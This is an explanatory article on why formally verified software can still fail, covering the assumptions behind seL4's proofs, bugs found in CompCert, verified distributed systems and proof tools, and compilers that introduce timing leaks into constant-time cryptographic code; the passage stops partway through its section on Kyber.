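# Compiler, hardware and side-channel failures beneath formally verified software

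## What does a proof about software assume about the compiler and the machine?

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a program or circuit meets a written specification. A proof covers every possible input, whereas testing tries only some. Researchers have produced such proofs for a C compiler, an operating-system kernel and, in November 2026, the machine code of the Signal messaging protocol.

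A compiler translates a program, a processor executes the translation and memory chips hold the data. A proof about the program usually assumes that most of these parts work correctly. If one of them doesn't, the program can fail in a way the proof seemed to rule out. Such failures have come from compiler bugs, secrets that leak through timing, faulty firmware, flipped memory bits and processors that return wrong results without reporting an error.

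### From source code to circuits

A C program depends on roughly these layers:

- Source code is the text that programmers write.
- A compiler translates source code into assembly code, a readable notation for machine instructions. If it silently produces code that does not behave as the source should, the error is a miscompilation.
- An assembler turns that notation into numbers, and a linker joins separately compiled pieces into one file and settles their addresses.
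- The binary is the finished file of machine code that the computer loads.
- The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the published description of what each machine instruction does. Arm, RISC-V and x86 are the common families. An ISA traditionally leaves timing out.
- The microarchitecture is the way a particular processor implements its ISA. It includes caches (small, fast copies of recently used memory), branch predictors (circuits that guess which instructions come next) and various buffers.
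- Microcode and firmware are updatable low-level code inside the processor and on the board. They run beneath the operating system.
- Circuits are the physical transistors and wires. Design tools generate them from a cycle-by-cycle description of the hardware at what engineers call register-transfer level (RTL).

The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the interface between software and hardware. Compiler writers rely on it, and chip designers try to satisfy it. A software proof normally omits whatever the ISA omits, which is why it misses side channels. These leak secrets through timing, power use or other effects outside a program's intended outputs.

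### The form of the theorem

Most large software proofs compare a short, abstract specification with the real code. The code refines the specification when the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, a 2013 paper on the kernel of that name, put this in symbols. Take any starting state s and any sequence of steps e, and let execution(X, s, e) be the set of observable states that system X can reach. Code C refines specification A when, for all s and e,

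execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e).

Suppose a specification lets a memory allocator return any free block. Code that always returns the lowest free block refines this specification, but code that returns an occupied block even once in a billion calls does not. If a binary refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, then the binary also refines the specification.

Every theorem of this sort is conditional:

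If the assumptions hold, then every execution of the program satisfies the specification.

When an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, just as "if it rains, the match is off" is still true on a dry day, but nobody can use the theorem to establish its conclusion.

A proof's trust boundary is the lowest layer that the proof covers. Its trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has no proof of its own but must work correctly for the theorem's conclusion to hold in practice. For a proof about C code, the boundary is the C code, and the TCB includes the compiler, the linker and all the hardware. It also includes things outside the program, such as the proof checker and the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's machine code. A proof checker checks those lines, so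 people don't have to, but people must still trust the processor and about 26,000 lines of specifications and mathematical description of the 64-bit Arm instruction set.

### Three theorems about seL4

The seL4 kernel is a good example because its developers publish their assumptions. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where no hardware protection can contain its bugs. seL4 is a microkernel, so drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system, and that it is used in autonomous aircraft and electric cars.

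Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) first proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code refines its specification. The theorem rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer accesses and all other undefined behaviour, but it does not show that the specification is good. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that whether people have built the right system is not a formal question. However, one can prove that the specification has particular properties people want.

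Integrity is one such property. It means that a program can change only what it has authority to change. Authority in seL4 comes from capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that pair an object with a set of access rights. If program S2 has the right to read program S1's memory but not to write to it, the integrity theorem implies that nothing in S1 changes while S2 runs, whatever kernel calls S2 makes.

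Confidentiality concerns reading instead of writing. Its formal version is a kind of noninterference, which means that changing secrets cannot change what an observer sees. Murray and colleagues consider two runs of the kernel, from states s and t, and a partition p, which is an isolated group of programs. The two states agree on everything that may legitimately reach p: its own contents, the contents of any partition that may send it information, and the scheduler's data. They may differ everywhere else, which is where the secrets are. For all such s, t and p, p's view must be identical in both runs after any given number of steps.

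Refinement does not automatically preserve such a property. If a specification leaves a choice open, code that makes the choice by looking at a secret still refines it. Murray and colleagues therefore required all the states that the two runs could reach to agree, which leaves no choice open in anything p can see. They could then prove confidentiality on the specification, which they estimate took a tenth of the effort, and extend the result to 8,830 lines of C.

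The theorem has four explicit conditions: the kernel's starting state satisfies its internal invariants, the access policy is well formed and matches that state, the timer is the only enabled interrupt, and no program can destroy a channel between partitions. Assumptions about the compiler and the processor are built into the mathematical model of C and the machine, which all the definitions use, rather than listed as conditions.

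### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

In 2009, seL4's proof assumed that the compiler was correct. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, a later tool has removed the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base on Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V by checking the compiler's output against the source code, a method called translation validation. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions.

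The proof assumes that about 340 lines of Arm assembly, and a similar amount on other architectures, are correct. These lines handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. The proof also begins only once the kernel is in memory in a consistent initial state, so it does not cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to a precise, executable specification, so verifying the current version should be possible in principle.

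A processor translates the addresses a program uses into physical ones and keeps recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The kernel has to manage the TLB and the caches. The proof assumes that the assembly layer does this correctly and that doing so does not affect the kernel's own behaviour. Address translation can also change how the kernel reaches its own memory. The developers proved a set of conditions that they believe is sufficient to deal with this, but the machine-checked proof does not guarantee that the set is complete, and the seL4 Foundation says readers have to trust the team on that.

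Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor, so a misbehaving card could overwrite the kernel. seL4's proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved. Anyone who uses one must verify its driver for the theorem to still hold. Many chips contain an IOMMU, a unit that confines devices to certain regions of memory, but none of seL4's verified configurations accounts for it.

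The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it works as the formal model predicts and that it runs within its operating conditions. Heiser notes that the Arm and RISC-V ISAs now have formal descriptions, to which the seL4 binary proof connects, but that nothing guarantees that a given processor matches its description. If someone overclocks the chip, irradiates it or flips bits in its memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows (Rowhammer), the proof's guarantees no longer apply.

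The assumption about side channels applies only to confidentiality. It is that the hardware model captures every relevant route for information, which the seL4 Foundation explicitly says is false. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, which pass information through stored values, but not timing channels. *Time Protection* (2018) describes the traditional distinction between the two, under which exploiting a timing channel requires the communicating parties to share a notion of time. The proof therefore does not cover Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from traces in a processor's caches.

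| Assumption | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assembly code, boot code, cache and TLB management | needed | needed | needed |
| Hardware that matches the model; no misbehaving DMA devices | needed | needed | needed |
| Correct compiler and linker, where no binary proof exists | needed | needed | needed |
| A well-formed access policy that matches the initial state | – | needed | needed |
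| Only timer interrupts; permanent channels between partitions | – | – | needed |
| No information channels beyond those in the hardware model | – | – | needed |

All three theorems also depend on a consistent logic and a proof checker that has checked them correctly. The developers think a problem with either is very unlikely and advise readers to worry about the machine instead. That seems right for seL4, whose checker, Isabelle/HOL, confines the critical code to a small core. Proof checkers do have bugs, however. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) refers to two postmortems from August 2026 on soundness bugs in the checker of Lean, another proof assistant.

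### Which seL4 has a proof

Andronick stressed in *V ⋁ ¬V?*, a 2022 talk for seL4's users, that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel. The proofs apply only to particular combinations of processor, board and build options. Of the eleven RISC-V entries in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms*, only the HiFive Unleashed board has a proof configuration.

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later results from Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains and extends the proofs. These are functional correctness for the RISC-V version with real-time extensions (MCS) in June, and confidentiality on 64-bit Arm in August. The "fast path" is a hand-optimised route for messages between programs.

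| Configuration | Processor and board | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | Armv7, Sabre Lite | functional correctness with fast path, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, system initialisation |
| ARM, i.MX8MM | Armv7 with floating point, IMX8MM-EVK | functional correctness with fast path |
| ARM_HYP | Armv7 in hypervisor mode, Tegra TK1 and Odroid XU4 | functional correctness with fast path |
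| ARM_MCS | Armv7 with MCS, Sabre Lite | design level only, not yet the C code |
| AARCH64 | Armv8 in hypervisor mode, Tegra X2 and others | functional correctness with fast path, integrity, confidentiality |
| RISCV64 | 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | functional correctness without fast path, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness |
| RISCV64_MCS | 64-bit RISC-V with MCS, HiFive | functional correctness |
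| X64 | 64-bit x86 PC | functional correctness without fast path |

No proof covers seL4 configurations that run one kernel across several processor cores, or the x86 kernel with hardware support for virtual machines. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a serious flaw in that unproved x86 configuration. A malicious virtual machine and its manager, working together, could run arbitrary code in kernel mode.

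### Three kinds of gap

Nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that over the same period the developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. Failures beneath or beside a proof relate to its theorem in different ways.

A false assumption is a gap in which a lower layer does not behave as the proof assumes. For example, the proof for verified Armv7 kernels assumes that cache management cannot affect the kernel's behaviour, but before version 16.0.0 a program with enough authority could crash these kernels by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped.

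A theorem stays true when software fails in a way the proof doesn't cover. In the 2013 kernel, a partition could delay the next one by starting a system call just before its own time slice ended. It could then pass information through the length of the delay without violating the confidentiality theorem.

An unverified component is code that the proof relies on but does not cover, so the proof does not rule out bugs in it. Before version 16.0.0, the thread-switching code in Arm kernels running in hypervisor mode mishandled the PAR_EL1 register, so one thread could overwrite another's value, even in verified configurations.

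A false assumption can be hard to distinguish from an unverified component, since "this assembly code is correct" is itself an assumption. The practical difference is that programmers can patch or verify a faulty component, whereas a wrong assumption about the machine requires them to revise the model and recheck every other program whose proof relies on that assumption.

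## What bugs have been found in verified compilers and other verified software, and where were they?

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Researchers have still found bugs in it by feeding it random programs, reading its code and extending its proof. Almost all of these bugs were in parts that the proof does not cover. Studies of other verified software have found a similar pattern.

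### CompCert's theorem

Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert from scratch, together with its proof, in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification for fun and profit*, put the effort at six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq. The main theorem holds for every source program S and all generated code C:

If compile(S) = OK(C), then every behaviour of C improves on some allowed behaviour of S.

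A behaviour is the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, plus whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. A program goes wrong when it has undefined behaviour, meaning that it does something for which the C standard prescribes no result, such as reading past the end of an array. Behaviour b improves on b′ if the two are identical, or if b′ goes wrong and b matches it up to that point. Suppose the source program reads a number, prints it and then goes wrong. The compiled program must also read and print the number, but after that it may do anything. If the source has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program must behave in a way the source allows, so any property that holds for all behaviours of the C code also holds for those of the assembly code.

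The theorem does not apply if CompCert stops with an error, so a compiler crash never contradicts it. Execution time and memory use are not part of a behaviour, so the theorem does not cover timing leaks or stack overflows. S and C are syntax trees, the data structures in which a compiler holds a program, so the proof starts after CompCert has read the source file and ends before it writes out any assembly code.

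*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) covers everything on either side of those two points. The table follows a program from top to bottom.

| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | an external program inserts other files and expands abbreviations | no |
| Parsing | CompCert turns the text into a syntax tree | mostly |
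| Elaboration | CompCert adds types and simplifies the tree | no |
| Type-checking | CompCert checks that the types fit together | yes |
| Compilation proper | 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, including every optimisation | yes |
| Expansion | CompCert replaces shorthand such as "copy this block" with real instructions | no |
| Printing | CompCert writes each instruction as text | no |
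| Assembly and linking | external programs produce the binary | no |

According to CompCert's manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. Some stages, typically preprocessing, have no proof because nobody has a mathematical specification for them. Within compilation itself, some code doesn't need a proof. For example, the program that assigns variables to registers is unproved, but a proved checker examines its output each time, so a mistake there makes compilation fail instead of producing wrong code.

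### Random testing

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. Each program performs a long computation and prints a checksum of its global variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. When one checksum differed from the rest, they suspected a bug in the compiler used for that run. This method would fail if several compilers made the same mistake, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

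Testing compilers with Csmith requires each test program to have exactly one correct result. But the 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 points on which compilers may choose freely, so Csmith analysed each program as it generated it, discarded unsafe fragments and added run-time checks, for example around arithmetic that might overflow.

The team reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison between two small variables, so the compiled code treated 1 as greater than 255.

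The team found six miscompilations in CompCert, all in the unproved front end. In one, a function returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. Since `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors returned 0 because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Leroy responded by moving C's implicit conversions between number types into the proved part of the compiler.

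Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of PowerPC. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The formal description set no limit on the field because its developers expected the assembler to reject oversized values, which it did.

Csmith found bugs in the middle end, where optimisation happens, of every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing on CompCert, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find any miscompilation.

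Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, tested CompCert again after it had gained 64-bit integers, a better register allocator and inlining, which copies a function's body into the places that call it. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, this time with heavy inlining, and found no miscompilations. In a comment on Regehr's post, Leroy wrote that Csmith had found many cases that the new compiler failed to handle, making it stop with an internal error. The theorem allows such stops, so testing was the only way to find them.

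With their optimisers off, GCC and LLVM's C compiler did almost as well as CompCert in Regehr's tests, with one miscompilation in GCC and none in LLVM. But CompCert passed with its optimisations on. The code it produces generally runs twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and about 10% slower than code from GCC's first optimisation level.

### After the proof ends

Monniaux and Boulmé found that most of CompCert's later bugs were in the final steps, expansion and printing. The printing code has a separate case for each instruction, and programmers can easily get a rare one wrong. CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. The bug went unnoticed because CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer explicitly asks for one. A version of CompCert for Kalray's KVX processor printed "and" in place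 of "nand" until its developers caught the error by compiling random programs.

Expansion is harder to get right. When a C program copies a structure, CompCert carries a single "copy this block" instruction through all its proved passes and then replaces it with real loads and stores. The replacement depends on the block's size and alignment and on which registers hold the addresses. A faulty check for whether two of these registers were the same made CompCert emit wrong code for 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V. The code assembled and linked normally, so no later step caught the error.

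Besides these bugs in unverified components, Monniaux and Boulmé describe false assumptions, which are harder to notice because the proofs still succeed. Expanded instructions often need spare registers for intermediate values, and CompCert's proof relies on a list of the registers that each expansion overwrites. On three architectures, the list omitted some of these registers. No program was compiled incorrectly, because CompCert happened not to use the omitted registers for values needed later.

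A later optimisation could have changed that, because some expansions overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, where the processor jumps when the function ends. Compilers often skip saving this address in functions that call no others. If someone had added that optimisation to CompCert for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, they could have proved it correct, and the compiled functions would still have returned to the wrong place.

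The KVX version also modelled the processor incorrectly. The KVX has a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. CompCert's model treated any address outside the program's own variables as invalid, but the processor checks only whole pages of memory, often 4,096 bytes each. If a variable fills the first 100 bytes of a page, loading the next byte returned 0 in the model, but the processor returns whatever is stored there. An optimisation that relied on getting 0 could have had a complete proof and still been wrong. The developers fixed the model by letting the instruction return any value for an address outside the program's variables.

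CompCert's model also assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed. An optimisation that has been proved correct could therefore, in principle, delete the code that handles a failed request, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

They consider most of the bugs they describe to be ordinary programming errors that systematic tests of every instruction and every case would catch. They think researchers have put too much effort into the proof assistant and too little into checking CompCert's assembly language against real processors. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they think a developer is very unlikely to trigger one by accident and so prove a faulty optimisation correct.

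### A bug in a proved pass

One bug in CompCert 2.4 was in a part that did have a proof. Researchers at Seoul National University found it while extending the proof to programs compiled in several pieces, and their example uses two files.

```
/* a.c */
int x;
extern int *const xptr;
int main() { x = 1; *xptr = 0; printf("%d\n", x + x); }

/* b.c */
extern int x;
int *const xptr = &x;
```

The second file makes `xptr` point to `x`. The main program sets `x` to 1, then changes it to 0 by writing through `xptr`. It should print 0 + 0, which is 0, but it printed 2 when compiled with CompCert.

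CompCert compiled the first file without seeing the second. Because `xptr` is constant, CompCert's analysis of read-only memory inferred its contents, but did so incorrectly because the value was in the other file. CompCert then treated `x` as still 1 after the write and computed 1 + 1.

The proof was correct, but in version 2.4 the theorem applied only when S was a whole program compiled as one piece. These two files did not meet that condition, and neither do most large C projects, which consist of many files. CompCert's developers fixed the bug and, in version 2.7, extended the theorem to separate compilation and linking.

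The Seoul team also found a false axiom, or unproved assumption, in CompCert 2.4's proof. CompCert used helper functions for some 64-bit arithmetic, and the axiom was that it would always find the right ones. A program could violate this assumption by defining its own function with a helper's name. In the team's example, converting 5.0 to an integer then gave 3. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs from the axioms that connect CompCert's proved code to its unproved code, but the Seoul team's example shows that axioms still need checking.

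### Verified distributed systems

Compilers are unusual in having a precise job and little contact with the outside world. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to find 16 bugs in three research prototypes that have to deal with networks and disks. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement even if some crash. Chapar stores data on several servers and ensures that no client sees an effect before its cause.

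| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | – |
| Shim layer, which connects proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |

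Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols. For comparison, a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The team stresses that the total numbers of bugs are not comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. Verdi's developers expected one read from a network connection to return a whole request, but a read can return only part of one, which crashed the server. Chapar's servers applied an update again whenever the network duplicated a packet, which could overwrite newer data. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs.

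Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had not tried to prove that their servers would keep running, so these failures did not contradict their theorems. One crash occurred in code generated from the proved part of Verdi. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function used up the stack, and the proof did not cover stack use.

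The tool bugs were potentially worse, because they could invalidate any proof. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool read the first line of output, which reported no errors, and stopped before the line about the crash. It then approved and built any program, even one with a false assertion.

The team exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this filtering. Many applications would depend on it, however, so users need to know exactly what a specification includes.

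### Testing the verifiers

Since then, researchers have used random testing, or fuzzing, on the tools that produce proofs. Dafny, the language IronFleet's developers used for their proofs, is a common target because companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use it. A Dafny programmer writes a specification next to the code, a verifier checks that the code meets it, and a compiler translates the code into another language. A bug in the verifier can let a faulty program pass, and a bug in the compiler can introduce errors into a correct program after verification.

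Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues built the first fuzzing framework for Dafny, described in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*. It generated programs whose correct verdict was known in advance, so it could test the verifier as well as the compiler, but it left out loops and recursion. In 2024, *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* introduced two more tools, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a system that briefly fuzzes each proposed change to Dafny's compiler so that developers can catch new bugs before release.

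People have found bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler that undermine its guarantees. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) therefore presents replacements, proved correct, for the compiler and for the part of the verifier that generates the conditions to be proved. Both handle a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursion, and the new compiler translates this subset to CakeML, which already has a verified compiler.

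*Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) reports on fuzzing VerCors, another verifier. Verifier crashes can lead to wrong verdicts, as they did in IronFleet because of how its build tool handled them.

Compiler bugs can also produce false proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case in the proof assistant Lean, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A Lean function is logically defined to return nothing when asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean can optionally accept the result of running compiled code as evidence in a proof. Trail of Bits used this option to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which it could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's proof checker was not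 at fault. Proofs that use the option list it among their axioms, so readers can spot them, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

### A program that AI agents proved

AI agents can now write both programs and proofs. Donaldson (2026), who moved from formal methods to fuzzing, thinks verification projects that once took great effort may soon become mainstream. Such proofs still depend on the compiler and the program's runtime support code.

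*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format.

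The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would suggest the code was correct, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 105 million tests in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the proved code. This is partly because Lean's safety rules prevent many such errors even in unproved programs.

The agent found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems proved about it and used the size listed in a file without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made it run out of memory and crash.

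The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit number wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so when n was 2^64 − 1, the sum was 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte file could trigger this too. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

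### How much safer are verified compilers?

Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. They cite *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM*, which examined about 50,000 bugs reported over more than a decade. The comparison is rough because GCC and LLVM are much bigger, have far more users and compile more languages, and C++ alone accounted for about a fifth of their bugs. When Csmith put all three compilers through the same kind of test, the gap was smaller at first: 202 bugs in LLVM, 79 in GCC and, by Fonseca and colleagues' count, 11 in CompCert. The best evidence for CompCert is that, after its developers had fixed those 11 bugs, six CPU-years of testing and two million further programs turned up no miscompilations.

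Users can reduce the remaining risk by avoiding CompCert's unproved features. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, and a program turns it into C. A separately written program checks the C code against the diagram before CompCert compiles it. Framatome uses none of CompCert's unproved extensions, which include inline assembly, and it still tests the finished system thoroughly.

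Programs that avoid the extensions still rely on some unproved code. Framatome's generated programs contain long runs of structure copies, mainly where they route input and output signals, and these copies go through the expansion step that once produced wrong code on four architectures. Berard and Kreckel moved most of that step into the proved part of a CompCert variant, which splits each copy into simple pieces under a proof and leaves only a one-to-one translation unproved. The change also made the functions that copy input signals run 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet adopted the variant in its production tools.

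## Why do ordinary compilers undo constant-time code?

Like CompCert's theorem, the standard that ordinary compilers follow does not cover running time, so a compiler may replace any code with other code that gives the same results. This freedom makes optimisation possible, but cryptographers need the running time of their code not to reveal secret keys. They write constant-time code to ensure this, and compilers sometimes turn it back into code that leaks.

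### Constant-time programming

In constant-time code, no branch, memory address or variable-latency instruction depends on a secret. Each of these can affect how long a program takes.

A branch, such as an if statement, sends the processor down one of two paths, which may take different times. Even if the paths are equally long, the processor predicts which one comes next, and a wrong prediction causes a delay. Memory addresses also leak through caches. When a program looks up an entry in a table, the processor copies that entry into a cache, and another program on the same machine can often work out which entry it was by timing its own memory accesses. Some instructions, such as division on many processors, also take longer for some numbers than for others.

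Constant-time code can still take longer on a long message than on a short one, as long as the length isn't secret.

Suppose a program must choose x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An if statement would branch on the secret, so cryptographers use arithmetic instead:

```
mask = -bit;
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

Computers represent −1 as a number whose bits are all 1, so the mask is all 1s when the bit is 1 and all 0s when it is 0. AND (`&`) keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers, OR (`|`) keeps those that are 1 in either, and NOT (`~`) flips every bit. With four-bit numbers x = 1100 and y = 1010, the calculation goes as follows:

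| Secret bit | mask | x AND mask | y AND NOT mask | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1100 | 0000 | 1100, which is x |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1010 | 1010, which is y |

The program carries out the same operations in both cases, so its running time should not reveal the bit.

### How a mask becomes a branch

LLVM first translates source code into an intermediate language that is the same for all processors. A series of passes then optimises the intermediate code, and a separate back end for each architecture turns it into machine instructions.

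One of the passes, InstCombine, looks for arithmetic that it can simplify. It recognises that the masked code just chooses between two values, and replaces the whole calculation with one `select` instruction, which means "x if the bit is 1, otherwise y". The back end then has to express `select` in the instructions of a particular processor. Michael Scott, a cryptographer, showed the effect in a reply to Purnal's *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (2024). On 64-bit x86, Clang, LLVM's C compiler, used a conditional move:

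```
test    esi, esi     ; is the secret bit zero?
cmovne  rdx, rcx     ; if not, copy x over y
```

This takes the same time for either value of the bit. For 64-bit RISC-V, Clang had no such instruction to use, so it produced a branch:

```
    beqz  a1, skip   # if the secret bit is zero, jump
    mv    a2, a3     # copy x over y
skip:
```

The processor now skips an instruction when the bit is 0, which is what the programmer was trying to avoid.

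A conditional move isn't always safe either. According to Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a later pass in the x86 back end can turn conditional moves into branches. The compiler can also use a conditional move to choose an address instead of a value. In BearSSL, a small cryptographic library, LLVM produced code that used one to pick the address of one of two values and then loaded from that address. The code has no branch, but the secret determines which memory the processor reads.

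None of this is miscompilation, because the program still gives the right results.

### How common is it?

*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) tested eight cryptographic libraries, compiled for six architectures with GCC 5 to 13 and LLVM 5 to 18 at up to seven optimisation levels. Each experiment tested one algorithm in one binary. Of 44,604 planned experiments, 37,818 finished. Most of the others failed because the library would not compile or the machine ran out of memory.

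The team ran each program in an emulator with different secret keys and kept all other inputs and random numbers the same. The emulator recorded every instruction and memory address, so any difference between two runs must have come from the key. To isolate the compiler's effect, the team used a handmade list to exclude leaks that were already in the source code.

They obtained 5,716 binaries. Of these, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch that the compiler had introduced, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. The problems appeared in five of the eight libraries:

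| Library | Flagged issues | Algorithm with the most |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | 7,109 | RSA (6,729) |
| Botan | 5,499 | Curve25519 (5,000) |
| BearSSL | 507 | RSA (400) |
| BoringSSL | 224 | ECDSA (120) |
| Libsodium | 2 | Curve25519 (2) |

The total of 13,341 is much higher than the number of distinct problems. Compilers often copy one function into many places, and the tool counted each copy in each binary. In Botan's Curve25519 code for MIPS processors, the same few issues appeared more than 100 times per experiment.

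The tool flagged nothing in OpenSSL, WolfSSL or MbedTLS, but this doesn't show that they are safer than the other libraries, because the study left out code that uses blinding. Blinding mixes random numbers into a calculation to hide differences in timing. These three libraries use it for RSA and the P-256 elliptic curve, where the study found many of the other libraries' problems.

The percentages are shares of the builds in the study, not of the software people use. MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 had the most affected binaries, and the libraries' developers don't officially support many of the compiler and processor combinations tested. But the tool could miss leaks, because it compared only eight runs per experiment and did not look for instructions whose speed depends on their inputs. Schneider and colleagues did not check whether an attacker could exploit each leak.

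Newer compilers tended to cause more problems. The number rose with LLVM 12, which began to simplify masks more aggressively. Switching optimisation off reduced the number of problems but did not eliminate them.

Compilers also changed code other than masks. Botan XORs a number with a carry value, which has no effect if the carry is 0. For RISC-V, LLVM 15 added a branch to skip the XOR in that case, although the researchers think the branch is slower than the XOR. In BoringSSL, LLVM split one branch with a complicated condition into two, so the path taken revealed which part of the condition was true.

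The researchers could not find a way to tell from source code whether a pattern was safe. One widely copied implementation of the Poly1305 algorithm uses masks, and every compiler they tried left it intact. After seemingly harmless edits, such as moving the mask calculation into its own function, compilers started adding secret-dependent operations.

### A verified library

HACL* is a library whose developers proved that its source code has no secret-dependent branches or addresses. Its function `cmovznz4`, a conditional move, uses the masked select to choose between two four-part numbers. For RISC-V, some versions of LLVM compiled this function to branches. For MIPS and 32-bit Arm, they produced code that used the secret to choose which address to read.

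The researchers reported this to HACL*'s developers and then tested a newer version. Their tool flagged the function that multiplies points on the P-256 curve on all six architectures, including 64-bit x86. The researchers suspected the same pattern but were not certain, because this function is much more complex.

HACL*'s proof is still valid. It covers the source code, and the developers never claimed that every compiler would keep that code constant-time. They advise people to use a verified compiler such as CompCert, and researchers have proved that a version of CompCert preserves the constant-time property. But most people compile HACL* with GCC or LLVM, so the proof doesn't show that the code they run is constant-time.

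### Recovering a key from Kyber

In June 2024, Purnal, of the security company PQShield, reported that a compiler had introduced an exploitable leak when compiling the reference code for Kyber. Kyber, now standardised as ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers.

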